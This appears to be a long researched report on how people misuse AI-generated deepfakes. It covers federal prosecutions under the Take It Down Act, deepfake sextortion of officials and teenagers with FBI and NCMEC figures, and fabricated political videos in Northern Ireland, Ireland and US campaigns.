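The maximum terms for the forgery count and both cyberstalking counts add up to 12 years, so at least three of Strahler's 15 years must come from the obscenity count. All 15 may come from it, because federal prison terms imposed at the same time run together unless the judge or a statute requires otherwise. The new forgery offence added at most two years and perhaps none. The harassment of the women may still have lengthened the sentence, since judges weigh a defendant's whole conduct when they choose a term within the legal limits.

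*Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, describes a second sentence from the same federal district. The man received 168 months for two offences involving images of minors and was not charged under the Take It Down Act.

After the sentencing, Dominick Gerace, the US attorney whose office brought Strahler's case, credited the new law and warned that "significant prison time will result from this repulsive conduct". His warning is true of the case as a whole but misleading about the Act. Someone who did to adults what Strahler did, and made no images of minors, would face at most 12 years on the same charges, ten of them for cyberstalking.

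Cyberstalking, the older crime, fits this kind of campaign well. It covers anyone who repeatedly uses the phone or the internet, with intent to harass or intimidate, in a way that causes serious emotional distress or a reasonable fear of death or injury. The maximum sentence is five years, according to an older announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio about a different defendant. The statute applies regardless of whether an image is real or looks authentic, or whether sending it to a coworker amounts to publication. Prosecutors are also using it elsewhere. WDEF's *New York man accused of harassing Georgia student with AI-generated nudes* (2026) reports federal cyberstalking charges against a man who allegedly harassed a college student for months with AI-generated nudes and racist messages.

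### Two men in Brooklyn who posted for strangers

On 20 May 2026, a year and a day after the Act became law, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges against two men who apparently had no contact with most of the women in their images. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York describes the allegations in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* (2026).

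Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, allegedly published at least 360 albums of AI pornography that showed about 90 women and drew millions of views. Fortune (2026), citing the criminal complaint, reports at least 240 albums and lists politicians, musicians and singers among the women. The FBI identified him by matching his account's profile picture with motor vehicle records.

Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas, allegedly published about 113 albums of about 50 women, which drew nearly a million views. Some of the women were celebrities, and others were private people, including recent high school graduates. The albums opened with ordinary photographs and progressed to nude or sexual ones. Beck reports that one album began with graduation pictures from a yearbook.

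Strahler's audience was far smaller than Shannon's alleged audience, but it consisted of people whose opinions mattered to his victims every day. Most of Shannon's alleged viewers were strangers who would never meet the already famous women in the albums. People who visit a site for fabricated pornography may also know that it is fake, so their opinion of the women may not change much. Shannon's alleged conduct is therefore a reputational attack only in a weak sense, though it can still degrade the women depicted.

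The Hernandez case is more like the Strahler case than it appears from the view counts. Hernandez's accounts allegedly advertised the women as real people he knew, and a former classmate who came across a yearbook album would recognise the face. That classmate could then send the link to the same people a direct attacker would have chosen.

The Brooklyn charges also show that the Act covers conduct that is hard to prosecute as cyberstalking. A cyberstalking charge requires proof of a course of conduct aimed at a particular person, with intent to harass or intimidate her, whereas someone can post albums of actresses for other users to enjoy without ever writing to them. Prosecutors could have convicted Strahler of serious crimes without the Act, but the Brooklyn complaints rest entirely on it. Prosecutors say each Brooklyn defendant faces a maximum of two years, although an indictment could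 add counts.

In July 2026 both prosecutions were still pending, and a judge had released Shannon on a $50,000 bond. Both men are presumed innocent.

### Who appears in the images, and what follows

Women make up almost all of the known victims, but estimates vary with what researchers count. Security Hero, a cybersecurity firm, surveyed deepfake videos online in 2023 and found that 98% were pornographic and that women were the targets in 99% of those, according to A&E Crime + Investigation. Michigan Public's broader estimate is that women and girls are about 90% of the victims of non-consensual deepfakes.

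Counts of public websites exaggerate the share of famous victims. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized the domains of 12 sites that sold AI-generated pornography of about 1,200 real people. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that these people were overwhelmingly women and mostly public figures, such as actors, athletes and politicians. A survey of such sites would miss images that a former partner texts to someone's boss. Few of the people who reported such images in the ten-country survey that Bengio and colleagues cite could have been celebrities.

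Victims are also often minors. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who handles these cases, told Michigan Public that most of them involve victims and perpetrators aged 14 to 16. Two years earlier he had never seen such a case, and he now has five or six at any one time. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate used AI to make explicit images of her, and she and other young people persuaded Congress to act with their testimony.

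The first woman's mother and coworkers received the images, and she could not know who else had seen them or what they believed. She could no longer tell which calls were really from work. Strahler called victims repeatedly and mentioned their home addresses in his threats. He had also posed as a sympathetic friend to the first woman, who had described her distress to him.

The court sealed parts of the record because they identified victims, which was sensible but leaves the public with little information about the effects on their jobs, relationships or health. Officials describe the damage in general terms. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office's announcement, *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), quotes Bragg saying that the images "follow victims into their careers and personal lives". The US attorney in Brooklyn spoke of "psychological, reputational,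 and financial abuse", nearly the same three kinds of harm that the Act lists. Prosecutors have an interest in stressing harm, so these statements are weaker evidence than victims' own accounts or a survey comparing victims with other people.

### Why these cases are hard to bring

Most cases begin only when a victim comes forward, and many victims don't know that they can. Strahler's campaign came to light because his first victim went to the police, and Bragg's twelve seizures began with one woman's complaint. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that Bragg's office had spoken to victims who thought nothing could be done about the images. The office also knew of domestic violence cases in which partners had threatened to release deepfakes.

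The next obstacle is the officer who takes the report. Faranda-Diedrich says police often think of Photoshop and assume anyone can spot a doctored picture. Officers who believe this may underestimate how much damage the pictures can do at the victim's workplace.

Investigators usually need the suspect's device to establish who made a forgery. Koltai says it is extremely difficult to identify the service that made an image without access to the person's devices or browsing history, because there are so many services. Strahler's case was easier than most. The victim had a recent former partner to suspect, Strahler confessed when questioned, and his phone led investigators to other women. By contrast, police in Baltimore County needed nine months to get into Darien's phone. An attacker who denies everything, uses a web service and deletes the history would be much harder to convict.

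A light charge may not stop harassment, even after a confession. Strahler continued until June 2025 despite misdemeanor charges and a protective order in January, a police warning in the spring, and the seizure of his phone in April. Ohio prosecutors had no more serious charge available at first, and federal prosecutors charged him only after the number of victims had grown.

Adam Scott Wandt of John Jay College of Criminal Justice told A&E Crime + Investigation that the behaviour is too widespread for federal prosecutors to take every case and that there is "a primary need for state laws". Almost every state already had some law on deepfakes before Congress acted, but a state can have several related laws and none that fits, as Maryland did with voice cloning. Beck doubts that the Act will do much against isolated attacks on one person. The federal cases so far have involved either dozens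 of victims or someone who persisted after repeated police intervention, unlike a man who sends one forged picture to one employer.

Investigators also have to contend with tools that are cheap and hard to shut down. According to Koltai, someone can turn a stranger's photograph into a convincing nude for a dollar or less, and the companies behind these services buy several domains so they can move when one goes offline. Cases against the sites that host the images can span several countries. Italian authorities alerted the US government to two sites full of fabricated images of famous women, American officials seized the domains in June 2026, and French police arrested a man in Nice who allegedly helped run them. Bragg wants to pursue the companies that host such material, which he calls "the infrastructure of crime". When he announced the Manhattan seizures, he had charged no one, and he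 said many similar sites were still operating.

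## Extortion: threats to publish fabricated images

James Strahler used fabricated pictures to demand real ones from women he had dated. Extortionists who write to strangers usually want money. In both cases, unlike in an ordinary reputational attack, the target sees the material before the intended audience does. The damage may never happen, but the target has to decide how to respond while expecting it.

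In ordinary sextortion, the attacker first has to obtain real pictures or videos of the victim. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises public complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes the usual pattern, in which an offender poses as someone of the victim's own age who wants a relationship, collects pictures or videos, and then threatens to publish them. Sometimes the offender opens with a threat, claiming to have a revealing picture. A fabricated image makes that threat more convincing because the sender can attach a sample.

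Anyone with a clear photograph online is therefore a possible target, including people who would never send a nude picture to a stranger. The attacker has less leverage over each target, though, because the victim of a fake can truthfully deny it. The threat works only if the victim fears that others won't believe the denial. That fear can be reasonable. Eric Eiswert, for example, faced fourteen weeks of disbelief in Baltimore County.

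### Identical emails to officials in Singapore and Malaysia

From 26 November 2024, public servants in Singapore reported emails that threatened to publish compromising videos unless they paid 50,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency that tracks the US dollar. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024) reported more than 100 recipients across over 30 agencies. The Straits Times' *Political office holders, govt agencies among over 100 victims of blackmail* (2024) reported that the recipients included five cabinet ministers.

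Hospital staff received similar emails that week. According to the Ministry of Health's *Statement on Extortionary Emails Sent to Staff of Public Healthcare Institutions* (2024), the senders had superimposed publicly available pictures of the victims' faces on obscene screenshots of a man and a woman. No one at the hospitals reported losing money. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Extortionary Emails* (2024) mentions more than 20 similar reports at the end of that month.

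Before the emails, in March and April 2024, police received more than 170 reports of similar threats sent by post, with the recipient's face on an obscene photograph. The Singapore Police Force's *12 Persons Investigated Following Police Investigations Into Extortionary Mails Involving Manipulated Photographs* (2024) doesn't mention AI in these cases, and someone could have made such pictures with older editing software. But the digital ministry called the November material deepfakes.

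Malaysian politicians received similar emails in September 2025. Wong Chen, the member of parliament for Subang, went to the police on 12 September. According to the police account quoted in Bernama's *Four Reports Of AI Video Blackmail Attempts Targeting Elected Officials Received* (2025), he had three days to pay 100,000 USDT, or a fake lewd video with his face would appear on social media. Three other politicians had made reports by 14 September. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said at least ten politicians had been targeted, including him, according to MustShareNews' *10 Malaysian politicians targeted in AI sex video blackmail, scammers demand S$127K*.

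The senders don't seem to have put much work into each target. Rafizi Ramli, a former economy minister, received a blurred screenshot and a QR code for payment. Bernama also carried the account of another politician, Puah, who described a single still image, the same price and the same three-day limit. A still takes less work to make than a video, and these accounts contain no evidence that a finished video existed. Focus Malaysia's *PDRM probes AI-generated porn threats against 10 politicians* reports that M Kumar, who heads criminal investigation for the Malaysian police, said the extortionists were relying on people's fear for their reputations.

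Rafizi wrote about the email on Facebook. Vietnam Star (2025), a minor outlet, reports that Wong told him within 30 minutes that he had received one too. Sending the same email to many people is easy, but it also helps them discredit it. A politician who denies a sex video may be lying, but almost certainly isn't if nine others produce the same email. Singapore's government achieved a similar effect by announcing the emails two days after the first reports.

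The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Harrassment Emails Involving Digitally Modified Images* (2026) warned of at least three new cases since March 2026, in which people received fabricated sexual pictures of themselves at their work email addresses. Victims contacted this way also learn that the sender knows where they work.

### Threats to young people

*Scammers using deep fake nude images to demand money from victims* (Cabael, 2024) describes a 21-year-old in Singapore, whom it calls John, who met a woman named Janice on a dating app in June 2024. She insisted on a video call. A few days after John and Janice first made contact, a friend told John about receiving a nude photograph that appeared to show him. The photograph showed John's face on another man's body. At least three other men in Singapore had similar experiences.

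John's case differs from the politicians' because the fake reached someone he knew. That left John a little less secrecy to pay for, but it showed him that the threat was real and that the extortionist, or whoever was using her name, could find his friends.

Children are also targets. Desai (2026), in *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*, reports a warning from Canada's national tipline that people are using AI to make sexualised images of children and extort money from them. A case involving a real photograph shows what a teenager can go through after such a threat. FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), a joint investigation by the American documentary series and the Associated Press (AP), describes a boy who sent a nude picture to someone he thought was a girl. The blackmailer then threatened to show it to his family, friends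 and boss. When he paid $500 and asked whether they were done, the blackmailer replied, "Not just yet. This isn't that simple."

He could have avoided that particular trap by refusing to send a picture. Refusal is no protection against someone who can make the picture.

### Paying, ignoring or disclosing first

The boy's experience follows from what an extortionist sells, which is a promise not to publish. The victim can't check whether the extortionist has deleted the image and can't go to court if the extortionist breaks the promise. The extortionist, who needs only to send another message to demand more, also learns from the payment that the victim is frightened, has money and knows how to send it.

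Paying is an even worse bargain when the image is fabricated, because an extortionist who deletes it could make another from the same public photograph, and so could anyone else. Payment may delay publication, which can matter to someone in a panic, but it can't remove the threat.

One argument for ignoring the threat is that extortionists lose their leverage once they publish, and publishing takes effort and may get their account closed. A sender who has written to hundreds of people has little reason to spend time on those who don't answer. But some do carry out the threat, as John found, and a person who ignores the message may spend weeks wondering whether the images will appear. An extortionist with a personal grudge is also less predictable than one who wants money, because the grudge is a reason to publish anyway.

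Telling the intended audience about the fake before the attacker does removes most of the extortionist's leverage, and it is easier than with a real picture because the victim has nothing to admit. It worked well for the Malaysian politicians, who had press attention, a minister on their side and colleagues who had received the same email. A 15-year-old has none of these advantages and may dread telling a parent more than the demand itself. The FBI notes that shame, fear and confusion often stop victims from asking for help. Telling one trusted adult is a smaller step than telling everyone, and probably the most useful one, because it ends the isolation that the threat depends on.

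### The arithmetic of a thousand threats

The table uses a simple calculation to show where AI matters. Its figures are invented, except the price of an AI image, which is the upper end of Kolina Koltai's estimate. It assumes that one person in a hundred pays $500.

| 1,000 threats (invented figures) | Images edited by hand | Images made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Making the images | $20,000 ($20 each) | $1,000 ($1 each) |
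| Finding addresses and sending | $500 | $500 |
| Income from 10 payers | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Share kept by those who move the money (20%) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Result | Loss of $16,500 | Profit of $2,500 |

The only cost that differs is that of making the images. Each payer brings in $400 after the money movers' share, so an extortionist who edits by hand needs 52 payers in a thousand to make a profit, while one who uses AI needs four. Repeat demands are a large part of the business. If five of the ten payers give in to a second demand of $500, the AI user's profit rises from $2,500 to $4,500 with no new images or addresses.

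If one target in a thousand paid the roughly $50,000 demanded in Singapore, that would cover the cost of editing every image by hand and leave $19,500. An extortionist who targets ministers therefore doesn't need AI. Cheap images matter most for small demands on ordinary people, because making a separate fake for each of them was previously not worthwhile.

The table omits the more common method, which is to persuade victims to send real pictures and takes hours of conversation rather than image editing. The FBI says that investment scammers already use AI to produce thousands of conversations quickly. The same tools would presumably make sextortion chats faster to produce, so AI could increase sextortion even without fabricated images.

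### How many reports involve AI

The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, and about 64,000 of them gave the person's age.

| Age | Submissions | Reported losses | Average per submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
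| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

The averages include people who paid nothing, so those who did pay lost more on average than the figures show. People in their twenties report most often, while the oldest victims lose by far the most money. Neither column measures the harm to teenagers, who have little money to lose.

The FBI does not report how many of these 75,000 sextortion submissions involved AI. Of the 89,129 extortion complaints of all kinds it received in 2025, 1,764 (about 2%) mentioned AI.

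The 2% is a poor guide to the true share. The label means only that the complaint refers to AI, and victims have no reason to mention AI if they never saw the picture or can't tell how it was made. Some of the 1,764 complaints also have nothing to do with reputation. In December 2025, for example, the FBI warned about criminals who alter photographs to convince families that a relative has been kidnapped.

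Reports about children come mainly through the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house to which platforms must report child sexual abuse material. According to AP and FRONTLINE, it received 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025 and had more than 40,000 by August 2026. *The Trap Hidden in a Teen's DMs* (Project Milk Carton, 2026) cites NCMEC's daily average of 137 for 2025, up 37% from the year before. The 2026 total averages 165 to 190 a day, depending on whether "by August" means the start or the end of the month. These totals do not separate fabricated images from real ones either. Adding them to the FBI's would count some cases twice, because the FBI passed more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to NCMEC in 2025.

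Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire and Florida Atlantic University surveyed American middle and high school students and found that nearly 15% say they have been victims of sextortion, three times the share a decade ago. Most of that decade came before nudification tools were easy to find, so AI can't explain the whole increase.

### Paid "relief" and free help

Some businesses sell help to frightened victims. On 12 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a lawsuit against the operator of what it calls a "sextortion relief scheme". It accuses the operator of misleading people into believing that it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court has temporarily halted the business, which the FTC names as Digital Forensics. The order does not decide whether the accusations are true.

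Victims have reason to doubt any such promise. A private firm can't compel a platform to name an account holder, arrest anyone in Lagos, or delete copies on a stranger's phone. Police can compel a platform to name an account holder, but an arrest in Lagos often takes them years. Someone who pays for help after paying an extortionist may lose money twice and miss the days when a free report would have been most useful.

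Free help exists in several countries. The Justice Department (2025) directs Americans to the FBI's tipline, 1-800-CALL-FBI, and to NCMEC's 24-hour hotline for cases involving children, 1-800-THE-LOST. Project Milk Carton points families to a free tool that helps get images taken down, which is separate from the removal duties US law places on platforms. Canada has a reporting hotline, Cybertip.ca. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation's *Sextortion or Sexually Coerced Extortion Help & Support* has advice for children, adults and parents.

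More than 60 teenagers under 18 around the world have died by suicide after financial sextortion since the end of 2021, according to Paul Raffile, a cybersecurity analyst interviewed by AP and FRONTLINE. Anyone in distress in the United States can call or text 988 at any hour.

### How far police can reach

Police tend to catch nearby accomplices first. Singapore's police investigated twelve people over the 2024 letters on suspicion of supplying bank accounts and SIM cards. In a case that began with the death of a 17-year-old Californian, a state court convicted a US-based accomplice in 2023, according to the Justice Department, while the main suspects were still in Côte d'Ivoire.

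Nigeria extradites suspects to the United States, but slowly. Arise News' *US Extradites Two Nigerians Over Sextortion Cases Linked To Teen Deaths* (2026) describes two men whom Nigerian authorities arrested in August 2023 and who reached American custody in August 2026. Sentences vary widely. The Justice Department's *Nigerian Brothers Sentenced in Sextortion Scheme that Resulted in Death of Teen* announced 17 and a half years each for two brothers from Lagos. Ogunsemore's *Third Nigerian jailed five years in US over sextortion case* (2026) reports that a 27-year-old Nigerian received five years in July 2026 for his part in a scheme linked to a death in Pennsylvania.

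Côte d'Ivoire does not extradite its citizens but does prosecute them. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Details Cross-Border Sextortion Cases Tied to U.S. Child Deaths* (2026) reports that courts there gave three men 20 years each over the Californian boy, who had paid $150. Other defendants received ten years. Those terms compare well with American ones, so a refusal to extradite doesn't have to mean that offenders go unpunished. The delay is harder to excuse, since three men received their sentences in July 2026 for extorting a boy who died in March 2021.

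All of these prosecutions are linked to deaths, and none is known to involve AI. The Justice Department's statement of 4 December 2026 connects 13 men to such cases in the two countries and mentions eight more awaiting trial in Côte d'Ivoire. NCMEC receives about that many reports of financial sextortion every few hours. AP and FRONTLINE conclude that most of these crimes are never solved.

Investigators rely on messages and payments as evidence, and both are getting harder to trace. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied information that helped to identify the Ivorian suspects. But extortionists now move victims quickly to encrypted chats, which platforms can't read, and the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026) gives NCMEC's view that encryption contributed to a 19% fall in all its reports in 2024. Extortionists collect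 money through gift cards, cryptocurrency and PayPal accounts in other people's names. Threats using fabricated images leave even less evidence, because an extortionist can email the threat with a payment code without a long conversation with the victim.

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to threaten to publish a digital forgery, but that helps little until police know whom to charge. Reporters found the man who extorted the Canadian boy. He is a student in Lagos called Ayomide, who showed them the chat history and posed for a photograph on condition that they leave out his full name.

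## Politics: fabricated scandals about candidates and officeholders

The Malaysian politicians who received identical blackmail emails could defuse the threat by publicising it. Candidates have less chance to defuse a fake that is already circulating, because voters decide on a fixed date and the attacker only needs people to believe it until then. Their opponents would also like the story to be true and may share it without checking.

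### A sexual video in Northern Ireland

On Good Friday 2022, a stranger asked Cara Hunter whether she was the woman in a video circulating on WhatsApp. Hunter, then in her twenties, was defending her Northern Ireland Assembly seat for the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) in an election less than three weeks away. The Irish Times' *Online abuse* (2022) describes a 44-second clip from an American porn site, in which a woman does a handstand during a sex act. The message also showed Hunter putting up election posters and, in a photograph from her private social media account, wearing a bikini. People shared the clip thousands of times, and strangers wrote to her from as far away as Manhattan. On Easter Sunday a man stopped her in the street and asked her for oral sex.

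Accounts conflict on whether anyone used AI to make the clip. Two months after the attack, The Irish Times reported that the woman's face was obscured, but later coverage calls the clip a deepfake. The BBC's *Creator of deepfake images of MLA yet to be found* reports that someone digitally placed Hunter's face over another person's, and in The Guardian's *‘It was extremely pornographic’* (2025), Hunter recalls a woman who "seemed to have my face". She later ran screenshots through reverse image search and found the original film, with the original woman's face. That fits a face swap, but it would also fit a clip that was only cropped or blurred. If the edit was that simple, the real photographs of Hunter were the main reason people believed the clip showed her.

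The SDLP advised Hunter to say nothing before the vote. She remembers the party reasoning that if 10,000 people knew about the video, 100,000 would know after a press release. She feared that voters would take her silence for an admission, but she followed the advice and tried to campaign as normal. In private, she had to explain the video to an uncle, whose friend had shown it to him, and then to her father.

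Police told her no crime had taken place. Because WhatsApp encrypts its messages, she could not trace who first sent the clip, and in 2025 she still didn't know. England and Wales have since made it a crime to create or share sexual deepfakes. Northern Ireland finished consulting on a similar offence in October 2025.

Hunter won by 14 votes, in the most marginal seat in Northern Ireland. The Guardian's interviewer has little doubt that the video reduced her vote, which is plausible, but no one measured the effect. In a contest that close, many ordinary things could have changed the result.

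Diane Forsythe, a Democratic Unionist Party candidate in the same election, responded differently to a similar attack. Someone falsely linked her to a pornographic video and put explicit screenshots beside her election posters, and the material spread widely less than a week before the vote. Her party condemned it at once and warned that anyone who shared it would face prosecution. She also won, but she was still receiving messages about the video six weeks later. The two cases, in different constituencies, are not enough to show whether silence or denial works better. Forsythe told The Irish Times that she at least had a press officer to speak for her, and that a teacher in the same position could lose their job. Eric Eiswert had a union to speak for him in Baltimore County, but many people didn't believe what it said.

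### A false withdrawal in Ireland

On 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, an account called "RTE News AI" posted a video that looked like a bulletin from RTÉ, the public broadcaster. According to The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race*, a synthetic newsreader announces that the candidate Catherine Connolly has withdrawn, and a synthetic Connolly confirms it. A fake correspondent then reports that the election is off and that her rival, Heather Humphreys, will become president by default.

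The video is an unusual reputational attack because it did not show Connolly doing anything disgraceful. It could still have changed how voters saw her by making them think she had quit, and it could have kept her supporters at home.

The Journal reported that the deepfake video Connolly condemned had more than 160,000 views on Facebook, while Osborne's *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says* reported almost 30,000 before Facebook removed the video. Neither figure measures how many viewers believed the video or could vote in Ireland.

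Art O'Leary, who heads Ireland's Electoral Commission, told a parliamentary committee that his staff caught the video "within minutes" of its appearance, according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. But it stayed up for nearly 12 hours, and Meta removed the account after the Irish Independent got in touch. YouTube, which had labelled the video as AI-made, took it down along with the channel. X left it up but labelled it as manipulated. Connolly issued a denial, asked the public to report the video and lodged a formal complaint with the Electoral Commission.

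ODIHR's *Ireland Presidential Election 24 October 2025* (2026), the final report of observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, notes that Ireland had passed legal powers against disinformation in 2022 but had not brought them into force. The Commission had to rely instead on a voluntary arrangement with the platforms. Connolly's legal options were also limited. Jane Bourke, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake ‘highlights gap in law’* (2025), called it "a challenge" to bring any meaningful action over such a video under Irish law.

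Connolly won with 63% of first-preference votes to Humphreys' 29%, according to International IDEA's *Ireland Presidential Election, 24 October 2025*. The video clearly didn't decide the election, although a small effect would be hard to detect with such a wide margin.

Other attacks in the campaign were cruder. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, and the Irish organisation Hope and Courage Collective tracked false content in the six weeks before the vote. ISD's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025) identifies 43 election posts with AI-made media. Most were of low quality, and 14% carried a label. In one TikTok video, an AI-made Connolly said she was a Freemason who loved money, banks and Hamas. The video had about 4,500 views and was still online without a label a week after the election.

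Accusations about the private life of another candidate, Jim Gavin, drew hundreds of thousands of views with no supporting evidence. Most platforms removed them only after his campaign had reported them and spoken to the media. Attackers with a receptive audience may not need a forged recording. The Irish Examiner's *Social media firms seldom acted on reports of disinformation* reports that European disinformation monitors found platforms rarely acted on the election posts flagged to them.

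### Party advertisements in the United States

In Northern Ireland and Ireland the attackers hid. American parties and campaigns now publish synthetic versions of their opponents under their own names.

On 17 October 2025, during a federal government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee posted a 30-second video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. WUFT's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) describes the video as showing him grinning and repeating, "Every day gets better for us". Schumer had said this to the news outlet Punchbowl. NOTUS reported that the committee generated the footage with AI and added a small watermark in one corner.

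The committee went further in March 2026 with a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator running for the Senate in Texas. Dale's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* describes an 85-second advertisement in which a lifelike Talarico reads his real old tweets about race, religion and transgender issues. The synthetic Talarico also praises the tweets, with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching", but there is no evidence that Talarico ever said anything of the kind. The invented remarks make him seem proud today of posts from 2021.

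A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that these were Talarico's own words and that the committee had only visualised them for voters, within legal and ethical limits. The source declined to comment on the added remarks. The label "AI GENERATED" was on screen for almost the whole video, in small and mostly faint type. Hany Farid, one of the analysts police consulted about the Pikesville recording, said he didn't notice the label when he first watched the video.

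*AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) examined six AI advertisements from Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit. The ads gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. In one, a singing Talarico celebrates "changing the gender of all your offspring", although he has said he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another shows him rolling out a welcome mat for armed men at the border. He had proposed a welcome mat there, but also "a lock on the door", which the ad left out.

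Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, released his own advertisement featuring a synthetic Talarico around the start of September. According to The Advocate, it opens with the line "In the beginning, God was nonbinary" and has Talarico call himself "a Christian who hates Christianity". *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that the script drew on real remarks but changed some of the wording and removed context. Such an advertisement is harder to refute than a complete invention because viewers who check it will find something close to the quoted words in the record.

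Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton’s Teflon-esque run ends in loss to James Talarico* that Talarico won in November, the Democrats' first such victory in Texas in decades. His win doesn't prove that the advertisements failed, because he might have won by more without them, and Paxton had a long list of scandals of his own. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotations without AI, since people on both the left and the right distrust it.

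Democrats also use the technology. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a plainly satirical video of Donald Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs. By 4 September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found at least 164 American political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, up from 33 in May, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Spending on them was just under $80 million. The count includes advertisements that attack no one, and the researchers regard it as an undercount.

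### A mayor in Georgia

Bianca Motley Broom is the mayor of College Park, Georgia. Over Labor Day weekend in September 2026, the Facebook page Everything College Park published photographs that appear to show her, a married woman, kissing a man in a bar during a city council retreat the previous January.

Motley Broom and others who were there say that someone altered the photographs with AI. Murchison (2026), writing in the local outlet SaportaReport, found support for this in the images, where the two people's positions change from picture to picture while the background stays almost identical. James Walker, a resident who was sitting beside the mayor, said that the man had hugged her and perhaps kissed her briefly on the cheek. The press had not reported any forensic examination, so the case for forgery rests on Walker's memory, the accounts of others at the bar and those inconsistencies.

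If they are right, the forger started from a real greeting and probably a real photograph. Nobody disputes that the mayor was in the bar that evening with a man who greeted her, so her denial depends on whether the kiss was on the cheek or the mouth.

The images appeared under the invented name "Webster Wallace", which the page's administrator says more than one person uses. Walker remembered a councilwoman taking photographs in the bar. The councilwoman denies taking them and denies any part in the images, though she told a council meeting that the mayor's behaviour that evening had appalled her. The page's administrator published two videos about the photographs in which he suggested that Motley Broom had used sexual relationships to advance her career. In another column Murchison writes that a Facebook account critical of the mayor called her a "whore".

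College Park's mayor, Motley Broom, publicly denied the story and said she was exploring legal action. The reports don't include view counts or evidence of whether residents changed their minds about her. Cities of College Park's size rarely have opinion polls, and a national fact-checker has little reason to look into a story about a kiss there. The only outside help for someone in her position may be a single local reporter.

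Crude fakes also appear in local races. In Baltimore County, someone circulated an AI image of Councilman Julian Jones that was meant to sway Jewish voters. Howard Libit, director of the Baltimore Jewish Council, called the image despicable but expected it to have no effect at the polls because voters couldn't "be swayed by what's obviously fake", according to CBS News' *Baltimore County Councilman Julian Jones speaks out against A.I.-generated picture of him*.

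### What held creators back in Taiwan and India

Many researchers expected a flood of deceptive deepfakes in 2024, when more than half the world's population lived in countries with major elections. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues asked 72 people close to two of those elections why it had not arrived, in 55 interviews totalling 64 hours. In Taiwan, around the January 2024 vote, they spoke to "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India, in the weeks after voting ended, they also spoke to creators, including influencers, political consultants and the founders of AI companies.

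One paper sorts synthetic portrayals of politicians by whether the maker disclosed or hid the use of AI, and by whether the portrayal flattered or attacked the politician. It uses "deep fake" more narrowly than usual, only for attacks that hide the use of AI.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a cloned voice of a candidate singing | "Auth fakes", such as a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's permission |
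| Attacking | "Deep roasts", such as rivals' faces swapped into a comic film scene | "Deep fakes", such as a speech altered to include controversial statements |

Hidden attacks turned out to be a small part of the total. Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and an obvious cartoon could do that as well as a forgery. Daepp and colleagues identify three things that discouraged deception:

- Law. In India a deceptive portrayal could lead to defamation charges. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, added visible watermarks to his work after a fake video of an actress caused a national outcry. Taiwan had made it a crime to share deepfakes of candidates.
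- Reputation. An influencer's account is worth money as long as followers and clients trust it. The founder of one marketing firm said that nobody would hire him again if they caught him "doing something shady".
- Social context. A fake has to fit what people already find plausible. When a video appeared to show an American member of Congress backing a Taiwanese party, the head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center knew it was false because the real event would have been world news.

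The evidence is limited because people who make political content for a living have reason to describe themselves as careful. The team also interviewed no creators in Taiwan, and the interviews predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026.

Still, the explanation fits the later cases. The NRSC, an identifiable organization with lawyers, used real quotations and a label, but it kept the label small and invented some lines, so its advertisements fall between the obvious and hidden columns. The people who attacked Hunter and ran the fake RTÉ account were anonymous, with no reputation to lose and little to fear from the law. Daepp and colleagues make the same exception for troll groups, content farms and foreign governments. Concern for reputation may also be restraining campaigns less than before. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Tuquero that the Trump administration's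 regular use of AI imagery is "a really normalizing force".

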